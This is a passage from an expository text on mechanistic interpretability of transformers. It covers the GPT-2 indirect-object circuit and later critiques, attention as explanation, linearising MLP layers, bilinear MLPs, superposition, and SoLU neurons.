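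To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced a head's output, only along chosen routes, with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people. A route could lead to the logits, for example, or to the queries of certain later heads, without passing through other heads. Working backwards from the logits, they found 26 heads.

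| Type of head | Number | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | word after first "John" | first "John" | copies "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | word after first "John" | same as duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | end | second "John" | turns name movers away from "John" |
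| Name mover | 3 | end | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | end | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | end | varies | replaces missing name movers |

The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads change the keys of the induction heads. The induction and duplicate-token heads supply values to the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which in turn change the queries of the name movers. Much of the information passed along this chain is the position of the first "John", which affects the name movers more than the name itself does. The induction heads therefore have a very different role here from predicting the next token of a repeated sequence.

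Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences about three unrelated people, and the circuit kept 87% of the original lead. They also removed various sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should lose about the same amount. The losses were close for random sets and for whole types of head, but when the researchers searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the entire lead. A circuit that leaves out the backup heads can look complete, because those heads normally do little for the answer. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the backup heads took over and the lead fell by only 5%.

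The circuit helped predict a mistake. It relies on one name being repeated, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that also repeated "Mary". The model then wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another "John" instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%. The study did not trace the computation inside the MLP layers. Removing any one of them except the first did little damage, but the model failed the task when all the later ones were removed together.

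### What later work changed

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also tested sentences in which both names are repeated. The algorithm Wang and colleagues proposed discards the repeated name and outputs the other, so it should fail on these sentences. The full model still had a lead of 2.1, and the isolated circuit had a lead of 2.7. When the sentence mentioned "Mary" three times, the model's lead was 1.2 and the circuit's was 3.2.

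The circuit did so well because the researchers isolated it by averaging out everything else, which removed the information that "Mary" was repeated too, so the duplicate-token heads could respond only to "John". Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits and found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 extra connections from the repeated mentions of "Mary". The heads that Wang and colleagues found therefore seem to be right for a wider range of sentences, but the three-step algorithm doesn't fully describe what they do. Faithfulness scores can also mislead, since an isolated circuit can succeed for a reason that doesn't apply in the full model.

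Researchers learned more about the pointer by training sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2's attention layers. The important features represented whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and". To check this, they changed the names and inserted filler text that shifted all the positions, but kept each name on the same side of "and". Using the induction layers' outputs from these altered sentences preserved about 93% of the lead, compared with setting those outputs to zero. Using outputs from sentences where only "and" was changed, to "alongside", preserved about 43%. So the heads were mostly passing on the name's place in the phrase "Mary and John", not its numerical position in the text. But the autoencoders for several later layers disrupted the task, so the researchers could not trace the whole circuit this way.

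In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) traced the circuit without training a dictionary. They split each head's W_QK into 64 pairs of directions, using the singular value decomposition described in the previous section. Usually 20 or fewer pairs, and often only two or three, were enough to account for a high attention score. One previous-token head mainly used a single pair, while a duplicate-token head used many, as expected if it has to compare whole tokens.

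The next step was to find the earlier heads that wrote most strongly in those directions. Working backwards from the name movers in this way produced a network that only partly matched the 2022 circuit. With only the most frequent connections kept, 52% of the network's heads were in that circuit, and the network contained 69% of the circuit's heads. It also had many parallel routes between layers 7 and 9. Removing the signal along a connection usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it usually made the model better, even though these changes hardly altered the residual stream as a whole.

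Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every prompt with their later method, ACC++. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. Both groups used name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), but it received different signals in each. If "Mary" came second, four earlier heads marked it with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", which is consistent with the autoencoder result about "and". If "Mary" came first, the signals were more generic.

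In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits instead grouped by the wording of the sentence. A multilingual model reused heads across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but the signals between those heads were often language-specific. The same set of heads can therefore perform different computations. ACC++ can find a signal that an MLP layer wrote, but not what caused the layer to write it.

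### When an attention pattern explains a prediction

These circuits help settle an older dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a small change to each input would change the output. They also found that very different sets of weights could produce equivalent predictions, and concluded that standard attention shouldn't be treated as an explanation.

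In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the result about correlations but objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A two-way classifier reduces a whole text to one number, so it isn't surprising that many different weightings give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention could still be one of several possible explanations.

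In their own tests on two news datasets, equal weights for all words worked almost as well as learned ones, so those datasets couldn't show much about attention. On other datasets, the learned weights clearly helped. When predicting diabetes from hospital records, a simple network that saw each word separately scored 0.40 with equal weights (on a scale where 1 is perfect), 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.75 with weights taken from the original model.

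Both papers studied recurrent networks with one attention layer, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the debate has concerned encoder models that classify text. In a transformer that predicts the next token, an attention weight is exactly the factor by which a head scales what it reads at a position. If the head acts alone, as in a one-layer model, the attention pattern and the OV circuit together explain its effect on the logits.

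A large attention weight may have little effect, because heads often attend to a default token with a very short value vector when there is nothing useful to move. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector when they plot attention patterns.

Composition makes patterns misleading in three ways:

- **V-composition:** the vector at a position may contain information from elsewhere. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but much of what they move concerns the location of the first.
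- **K-composition:** the reason for attending may lie at another position. An induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, yet its pattern may give that "Aunt" almost no weight.
- **Q-composition:** earlier heads may have changed what the reading position matches. The name movers attend to "Mary" largely because other heads have found that "John" is repeated.

An attention pattern is therefore good evidence of where one head read from on one run, but it isn't enough to show why the head attended there or which words the information originally came from. For example, suppose a head attends from "Labradoodle" to "dog". *LLMs Explain't* (2026) criticises the practice of inferring from this that the head captures the relation between a breed and its category. The pattern alone can't support that conclusion, because many different query and key features could produce the same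 weights.

Gradients aren't a fully reliable standard either. If an induction head gives "Sally" nearly all its attention, a small change to the key hardly affects the weight. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a gradient-based method would assign little importance to "Aunt", even though the head would not have attended to "Sally" without "Aunt". Part of the disagreement that Jain and Wallace measured could therefore come from the gradients.

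### Too many paths

Compositions in a large model are also hard to follow because there are so many routes. At each layer, information can pass through any one of the heads or bypass them all. With 12 heads per layer there are 13 options, so L layers give 13^L routes. Two layers give 169 routes, and the 12 layers of GPT-2 small give about 23 trillion, not counting routes through MLP layers. Most of these routes probably matter very little, but there is no simple way to tell in advance which ones matter.

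If the attention patterns are frozen, finding the total effect of one feature on a later one still takes little compute, because a single pass through the model adds up all the routes at once. Dividing that total among the heads is difficult, because two features separated by three such layers are connected by 13³ = 2,197 routes, and several long routes may share the same head.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the activations at every layer in terms of features. Each edge in the graph then crosses only one layer, so it can pass through several heads in parallel but never in sequence. With 12 heads per layer, the attention part of an edge splits into 12 contributions. Longer routes still exist as sequences of edges, but a researcher can discard weak edges layer by layer instead of listing every route.

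Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of getting the intermediate features. Two of them, training sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer and replacing attention layers with sparse substitutes, accumulated errors in the residual stream from layer to layer until the errors dominated the attributions. The researchers therefore chose the third, training autoencoders on the residual stream itself. This gives better reconstructions, but an edge between neighbouring layers now also passes through the original MLP layer, where the effect of one feature on another isn't linear. The attributions through that layer may be hard to interpret or may hold only for that prompt.

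## Why the same algebra stops at an MLP layer

At each position, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x),

where f is the fixed curve, such as GeLU or ReLU, that acts on each number separately. Everything before and after f is linear, so path expansion still works on either side of it. In a one-layer model with frozen attention patterns, the numbers that enter f (the pre-activations) are

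(Id ⊗ W_in W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_in W_OV^h W_E) t.

The expression for the pre-activations has the same form as the logits of a one-layer attention-only model, with W_in in place of W_U, and Elhage and colleagues read its terms in the same way. W_in W_E gives each token's direct effect on each neuron's pre-activation, and W_in W_OV^h W_E gives each token's effect when head h attends to it. After the activation function f, W_U W_out gives each neuron's direct effect on the logits.

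Because the nonlinearity f sits between W_in and W_out, we can't merge them into a single matrix, W_out W_in. We also can't carry the expansion through the layer, because the layer's output for a sum of terms is generally not the sum of its outputs for each term.

### A neuron that needs two inputs

Suppose a neuron at "door" should be active only if the subject is plural and a verb comes next. Let p and q be the strengths of these two features, and let the neuron compute ReLU(p + q − 1), where −1 is the bias.

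| p | q | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the output were the sum of one part that depends only on p and another that depends only on q, raising p from 0 to 1 would change the output by the same amount whether q is 0 or 1. It changes nothing when q is 0, so it would also change nothing when q is 1, and the last row would be 0 instead of 1. The table therefore can't be split into separate contributions from p and q, even if each contribution is nonlinear.

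A real layer has thousands of such thresholds, and a feature usually affects many of them at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that the features sparse autoencoders find tend to be combinations of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity to account for.

### Freezing the neurons

Attention became linear only because we held its pattern fixed, and the same trick works on an MLP layer. ReLU(z) equals g × z, where the gate g is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If we record every neuron's gate on one run and hold it constant, the layer becomes (leaving out biases)

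Σ_i g_i w_out,i w_in,iᵀ x,

where w_in,i holds the input weights of neuron i and w_out,i its output weights. Each product w_out,i w_in,iᵀ is a fixed matrix of rank 1. A frozen attention layer is Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h, which is also a sum of fixed matrices multiplied by coefficients from one run. GeLU works too, but its gates are fractions. For example, GeLU turns a pre-activation of 1 into 0.84, so the gate is 0.84.

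Freezing the gates in an MLP layer gives an exact split for a given run, just as freezing the pattern does in an attention layer. Elhage and colleagues' statement that GeLU "means we can't linearize through MLP layers as we did attention layers" is therefore too strong if taken literally. The contrast between the two layers must rest on something other than the presence of a nonlinearity.

The frozen neuron also fails in familiar ways. In the example, when p and q are both 1, the gate is 1 and the shares are 1 for p, 1 for q and −1 for the bias. If we delete q, the frozen neuron correctly gives 0, but if we delete both, it gives −1, which ReLU cannot produce. When only p is 1, the gate and all the shares are 0, so the frozen neuron predicts that adding q would do nothing, but it would actually switch the neuron on.

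GeLU can also be linearised in more than one reasonable way. At a pre-activation of 1, the gate is 0.84, but the slope of the output is 1.08, because increasing the pre-activation also opens the gate further. Using gates will therefore give different shares from using slopes for the same run. Attention has this problem as well, since a small change to a key also shifts the softmax.

### Twelve heads and 3,072 neurons

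The most obvious remaining difference is the number of parts. The table compares one layer of each kind in GPT-2 small, except for the row on pairs, which counts units in two layers of the same kind.

| | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 12 heads | 3,072 neurons |
| Rank of each unit's matrix | up to 64 | 1 |
| Rank-1 pieces in total | 768 | 3,072 |
| Pairs of units across two layers | 144 | 9,437,184 |
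| Coefficients to record for 1,024 tokens | 6.3 million | 3.1 million |

The gap grows when routes pass through several layers. Counting each neuron separately, there are roughly 10^42 routes through 12 MLP layers, compared with 23 trillion through the 12 attention layers.

Part of this gap arises because a head is a larger unit than a neuron. A head contains up to 64 rank-1 pieces, while a neuron is a single piece. If we count these pieces instead, the MLP layer has only four times as many as the attention layer. A head also has a coefficient for every pair of positions, while a neuron has one for each position, so beyond 511 tokens the attention patterns contain more numbers than the MLP layer's gates.

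An attention pattern is much easier to read, however. It is a table of words against words, and plotting it shows at once whether a head attends to the previous token. The gates at one position are a list of 3,072 numbers in no meaningful order, and we learn nothing from seeing that neuron 1,207 was on unless we already know what that neuron responds to. The 64 dimensions inside a head have no labels either, but we can treat the head as one unit because a single attention weight scales all 64 together, whereas each neuron has its own gate.

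### Which differences are of kind

In a plain MLP layer, the gate depends on the same number that it multiplies, so anything that changes a neuron's output also changes its pre-activation and may change the gate. This is at least one difference from attention that doesn't come from counting. An attention head uses separate weights for its scores and its values. For a given query, the score depends on only one direction in the source vector, so in the real model the vector can change in many other ways that alter the value but not the attention weight. When the pre-activation of a ReLU neuron changes, its gate stays the same only until the pre-activation crosses zero, and the gate of a GeLU neuron stays the same only approximately.

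Most recent models have gated MLP layers, and there this difference largely disappears. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues give the general formula in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Each neuron has two sets of input weights, w and v, and its activation is

(w · x) × σ(v · x),

where σ is a curve, usually SiLU. If we freeze the second factor, the neuron is linear in x, and separate weights compute the gate and the content, as in a head. The gate is less well behaved than an attention weight, though. SiLU(3) is 2.86 and SiLU(−1) is −0.27, so a gate can amplify the content or reverse its sign.

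In other respects, attention is harder to explain than an MLP layer. A neuron's pre-activation is linear in x, so 100 active features contribute 100 terms to it. An attention score has a term for each pair of query and key features, so 100 active features on each side contribute 10,000. Each neuron's gate also depends only on its own pre-activation, while an attention weight depends on a whole row of scores. It is therefore easier to explain why one neuron was on than why one head attended to "keys".

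We have to freeze part of either layer to trace it with linear algebra, and doing so loses part of the computation. The layers differ in kind in two ways. Attention is easier to trace in one respect, because a plain neuron's gate can't be separated from its content. The MLP is easier in another, because raising one attention weight lowers the others. The differences of degree, in the numbers of units and routes, probably matter more in practice because nobody can inspect 9.4 million pairs of neurons, but they could shrink if most neurons turned out to be irrelevant to a given behaviour.

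### Valid only for the input at hand

Dunefsky and colleagues object to tracing features through an MLP layer for a different reason. To estimate how much an earlier feature contributed to a later one, researchers usually multiply the earlier feature's activation by a slope, the rate at which the later feature changes with the earlier one. The slope depends on which neurons are active, so it differs from text to text. The estimate therefore describes one input and not the layer in general.

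In their example, a researcher finds that, on one text, a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP layer helps activate a feature after it. On other texts, a feature for English surnames might help activate the later feature instead, or the Polish feature might be active without the later feature responding. The result from one text can't rule out either possibility. Averaging over many texts doesn't solve the problem, because the average doesn't show how much the connection mattered on any particular text.

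We can test how far this objection also applies to attention by writing both connections in frozen form. Let the earlier feature write in direction d and let a later layer read along direction e. The strength of the connection is then

- through an MLP layer: Σ_i g_i (e · w_out,i)(w_in,i · d)
- through an attention layer, from position j to position k: Σ_h A^h_kj (eᵀ W_OV^h d)

Both formulas multiply products that depend only on the weights and the two directions by coefficients that depend on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues' formula for attention contains such a coefficient. A head may carry "plural" from "keys" to "door" in one text and give "keys" almost no weight in the next, so an attribution through attention, like one through an MLP layer, is valid only for the input it was computed on.

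A single head's connection can grow or shrink, but it can't change sign, because attention weights are never negative. The same is true of a single ReLU neuron, but the total over several neurons can change sign. If two neurons have products of 2 and −3, their total is 2, −3, −1 or 0, depending on which of them are on. The total over two heads could also change sign. However, listing the products of 12 heads shows everything the layer could do with this pair of directions, while a list for 3,072 neurons explains very little.

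Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, similarly object that an MLP layer has no "invariant edges" between features. They replace the layer with a sparse substitute that still contains a ReLU. They argue that the nonlinearity is acceptable in the substitute, though it was an obstacle in the original layer, because the substitute's units are interpretable. When a unit has a clear meaning and few units are active, a fixed weight into it is informative even though the unit can be off. This supports the view that the nonlinearity is a serious obstacle mainly when it acts on thousands of units without clear meanings.

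### Neurons as keys and values

An older description of MLP layers also makes them look like attention. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues call each neuron's input weights a key and its output weights a value. The layer compares x with every key and adds up the values, scaling each by how well its key matches x. If f were a softmax, this would be attention over a fixed set of learned memories. The only difference is that f doesn't make the coefficients add up to 1.

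To see what the keys match, researchers sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. The patterns mostly concerned surface wording up to layer 9, and more often concerned topics from layer 10 on.

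The values were harder to match to words. Geva and colleagues projected each value onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the one that followed the text that most activated the neuron. This almost never happened in the first ten layers. After that the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. The projection treats each value as if it acted directly on the logits, which is less plausible in early layers.

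The study also shows why readable neurons wouldn't be enough. On a typical text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. The exceptions often involved common words such as "the", or very short texts. A layer's output therefore usually combines hundreds of values, and the key-value description doesn't reduce their number.

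*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on recent models with gated MLP layers. One author judged 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B by their ten most activating texts, and found no clear pattern in 36. That is much worse than the 2020 result, perhaps because the 2020 standard of three matching texts out of 25 was easy to meet. Features from a sparse autoencoder did about the same, with no clear pattern in 35 out of 50.

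They also ran an automatic test in which a language model describes a unit and then predicts where it will be active. Neurons scored 0.71 and autoencoder features 0.78, but neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.68, so the test can't show much about either. A result more relevant to tracing is that keeping only the ten most active of the layer's 9,216 neurons reproduced just 16% of the variance in its output, so the computation at one position is spread over many neurons.

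### One procedure for both layers

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) writes both attention and MLP layers as φ(S)U, where S is a set of scores, φ turns the scores into weights, and U holds the vectors to be summed with those weights. In attention, φ is softmax and U holds the transformed vectors at the source positions. In an MLP layer, φ is the activation function and U holds the neurons' output weights. If both layers are lookups, one procedure should be able to trace both. The paper's method, UNPACK, records φ(S) on one run and passes credit backwards from the predicted token to the input.

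When credit reaches a neuron, UNPACK divides it among earlier components in proportion to what each supplied to the pre-activation. This amounts to freezing the gate. If a head supplied 2 of a pre-activation of 4, and the activation is 3.9, the head's share is 1.95, which is 2 times a gate of 0.975. (UNPACK also limits the shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.)

Passing credit backward through attention requires an arbitrary rule that an MLP neuron doesn't need. A neuron's output weights are fixed, so all the credit goes back through its pre-activation. In a head, the credit has to go back through the query, the key and the value. UNPACK gives each a third, but the equations don't imply this division.

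Chen and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored how strongly each component feeds later layers, then removed its output from the input of either the later attention layers or the later MLP layers. Within a layer, the scores agreed closely with the damage caused by removal, with rank correlations of 0.72–0.86 for attention and 0.86–0.96 for MLP layers, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, UNPACK recovered three known connections between heads and identified whether each ran through queries, keys or values in at least 95% of cases.

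These results provide limited evidence about MLP layers. The score for an MLP layer is the size of a component's contribution to the pre-activations, so it doesn't account for the nonlinearity that follows. The known connections in the indirect-object circuit are all between heads, so they can't be used to check the MLP scores.

A third check does trace credit through the frozen neurons. It deletes input tokens one at a time, starting with either the most or the least important, and measures how differently the prediction deteriorates in the two orders. UNPACK scored 0.085 on 300 sentences, compared with 0.084 for an existing method, Information Flow Routes, and −0.001 for a random ranking. Freezing the gates is evidently good enough to rank a prompt's tokens, but this test can't show whether the routes from those tokens to the prediction are right.

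Chen and colleagues stress that credit isn't the same as causal effect. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. The researchers had to compare against prompts without a repeated name to tell these components apart from the ones that mattered.

### Building neurons out of heads

Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that a single attention head of size 1 can exactly reproduce an MLP neuron with a SiLU activation. SiLU multiplies its input z by 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

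The construction adds one special position to the text. The head may attend only to its own position, with a score of 0, or to the special position, with a score of −z, where z is the neuron's pre-activation. For z = 2, softmax gives a weight of 0.88 to the head's own position and 0.12 to the special one. The values at these positions are 2 and 0, so the result is 1.76, which is SiLU(2). The head then multiplies this number by the neuron's output weights. Rescaling the curve also closely approximates ReLU and GeLU, with an error of at most about 0.02 for GeLU.

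Every MLP layer with such a curve is therefore a sum of attention heads, and everything that applies to heads applies to it. Freezing the new heads' attention patterns makes the heads linear, and is the same as freezing the neurons' gates. The difference in kind described earlier comes from the weights. An ordinary head has separate query and value weights, but these heads use the same vector for both, so what a head moves also determines where it attends.

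Huben and Morris hoped that methods for attention could then be applied to MLP layers, but the number of heads required is discouraging. A layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads and would need 49,152 more. They point out that MLP layers have twice as many parameters as attention layers but would need about 500 times as many heads. A related proof in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) also requires many heads. It uses N heads just to multiply by a matrix with N rows and applies the activation function separately.

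The proof shows that attention has no algebraic property that MLP layers can't share. But it doesn't make any neuron easier to understand, because plotting the 49,152 new patterns would show only how far each neuron was switched on at each position.

### Removing the elementwise curve

Another way to find out what the nonlinearity contributes is to train models without it. Pearce and colleagues study bilinear MLP layers, which are gated layers with no curve on the gate. Each neuron simply multiplies two readings of x:

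(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀ (w vᵀ) x.

This is a bilinear form like an attention score, except that the same vector appears on both sides. Let x = (p, q), w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The neuron then computes p × q, which gives 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the four rows of the earlier table, the same outputs as ReLU(p + q − 1). The output still doesn't split into a share for p and a share for q, but it is a weighted sum over pairs of inputs. The weights are the same for every text, so nothing needs to be frozen.

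The same holds for a whole layer. For any output direction, we can add up the neurons' matrices w vᵀ, each multiplied by how strongly that neuron writes in this direction. The resulting matrix Q shows how every pair of inputs affects the output. Since xᵀQx doesn't change if we average Q with its mirror image, we can treat Q as symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has eigenvectors at right angles. The output is then

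xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (u_i · x)²,

where each u_i is an eigenvector of length 1 and λ_i its eigenvalue. For the small example this gives p × q = (p + q)²/4 − (p − q)²/4. A feature that is active alone contributes equally to both squares, and they cancel. If both are active, only the first square remains.

Pearce and colleagues found this arrangement in a language model with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories. The output feature they studied is active on words such as "not" and raises the logits of positive words. It activates when a negation feature and a feature that had been promoting negative words are both present, and either one alone has almost no effect. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and the two corresponding terms have a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. The researchers say they picked this circuit because it was clear.

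Results were fairly similar across features in three models with up to 335 million parameters, with two eigenvectors usually giving a correlation above 0.75 where the feature was active. But the correlations depend heavily on the sparse autoencoder that supplied the features. When Pearce and colleagues trained one autoencoder 16 times as long, its average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed.

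The one case with a known answer was an image puzzle in which the correct label depended on how closely a handwritten digit resembled a hidden target image or its negative. The weights of a bilinear model trained on the puzzle had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was a picture of the target.

Leaving out the curve raises the loss only slightly. After training on the same amount of data, small bilinear models had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for models with the usual SiLU gate. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, was also converted by gradually flattening the curve into a straight line during further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for equally long with the curve in place.

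The elementwise nonlinearity therefore prevents us from multiplying out an MLP layer, and models can do nearly as well without it. But the multiplied-out expression is still long. With 100 active features, one bilinear layer has 5,050 different pairs to consider, counting each feature paired with itself. The output of a second layer also contains products of four features, of which there are about 4.4 million.

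The method also needs an output direction to start from. In a shallow model, the unembedding provides one for each token. For deeper models, Pearce and colleagues had to take the directions from sparse autoencoders they trained on the model's activations.

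## Why single neurons were hard to read

Tracing an MLP layer neuron by neuron helps only if we know what the neurons stand for. Attention-only models avoid this problem because path expansion describes them in terms of tokens and logits. In an MLP layer, researchers have to understand the activations themselves. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares weights to the instructions of a compiled program and activations to its variables, where an instruction makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables hold.

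In a one-layer model, we can trace a neuron's inputs to tokens and its outputs to logits, as in the previous section. But in 2021 Elhage and colleagues could rarely say what a neuron represented. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. This left most of the model's parameters unexplained.

The failure was surprising because MLP activations have a privileged basis, which should make features more likely to line up with neurons. MLP layers also have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and information that a layer doesn't need can bypass it.

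Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a vision model responds to cat heads, cat paws and the fronts of cars. If a trace leads to such a neuron, we don't know which of its meanings mattered, and each of its weights may be a compromise between several functions.

### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but a model can store a third feature there if the features' directions partly overlap.

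Suppose three features are represented by vectors of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other. The dot product of any two vectors is −0.5, so reading one feature also picks up −0.5 times each of the others. If features are never negative and only one is active at a time, a ReLU can remove this interference.

| Active features | Three readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
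| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is active, the reading is exact. If two are active, each is read at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel, and no method can distinguish this state from one with no active features.

The arrangement therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each feature is active at strength 1 with probability p, independently of the others, the arrangement's average squared error, summed over the three features, is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a dimension each and always guessing the average for the third has an error of p(1 − p). Sharing has the lower error when p is below 1/3, and at p = 0.01 its error is about 65 times smaller.

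Crowding features together would not be worthwhile without a nonlinearity such as the ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smaller case of two features that point in opposite directions along one line. The best linear reading recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when they are rare. The same kind of nonlinearity prevents us from tracing an MLP layer by linear algebra.

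The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so in a high-dimensional space the interference between any two features can be much smaller than 0.5.

### Why the axes lose

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. It used artificial data because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. One network had to compress five features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

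These hidden dimensions had no privileged basis, so the experiment couldn't explain why single neurons were hard to read. In a second experiment, closer to an MLP layer, a network with 40 ReLU neurons had to compute the absolute value of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x), so the network could handle only 20 features. That is roughly what happened when features were active at least 30% of the time, and every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic.

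This suggests that the axes do attract features, but that the gain from handling more features outweighs the attraction once the features are rare enough. Language contains a great many rare features. The researchers use themselves as an example, since language models know about several of them although their names presumably make up much less than one in a million tokens.

Later work has refined the toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained versions with 1,000 features and found that each feature's direction had a length close to 1 or 0, so the model mostly either stored a feature or dropped it. It was more likely to store frequent features. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changed the amount of superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and still describes a partial phase, in which directions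 overlap but the model drops some features.

Theorists have also found that computing with features requires a wider network than storing them. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed to store yes-or-no features grows only logarithmically with the number of features. But for certain families of tasks, a fixed-depth network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m such features. This limit still allows many features per neuron, so it gives little reason to expect readable neurons.

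None of this measures superposition in a real language model. That would require knowing the true feature directions, which researchers can only estimate.

### An activation function that favours neurons

If superposition causes the mixing, a layer that discourages it should have more readable neurons but make worse predictions. *Softmax Linear Units* tests this with an activation function called SoLU. It multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by a softmax weight computed across the layer, so strongly active neurons suppress the others. SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a feature spread over many neurons comes out weak.

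SoLU alone made neurons seem much more readable, but models using it performed only as well as standard models 30–50% smaller. Adding an extra layer normalisation after SoLU removed this performance loss, so the researchers used both in their main experiments.

For each of five model sizes, evaluators judged 60 neurons from a standard model and 60 from a SoLU model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron on passages that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as readable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so SoLU doesn't account for the whole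 improvement.

In a one-layer model, one readable neuron was active on base64 text, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits, and its output weights raised the logits of similar strings. In larger models, the researchers could finally interpret many neurons in the early layers, including separate ones for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

But the extra normalisation rescales the whole vector, so when no neuron is strongly active, it can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU has just suppressed. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the normalisation than before it. This check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests SoLU made some features easier to read and hid others.

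The researchers took these results as moderate evidence for superposition, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the normalisation let them through. The evidence is circumstantial because they had originally added the normalisation to help with training, which could also explain the recovery.

The researchers have since become more pessimistic about the readability test because it covers only strong activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron would pass the test despite being polysemantic. The same group's later study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), looked at the full range of activations and extracted features with a sparse autoencoder instead of relying on neurons.

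### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They expected this computation to involve heavy superposition.

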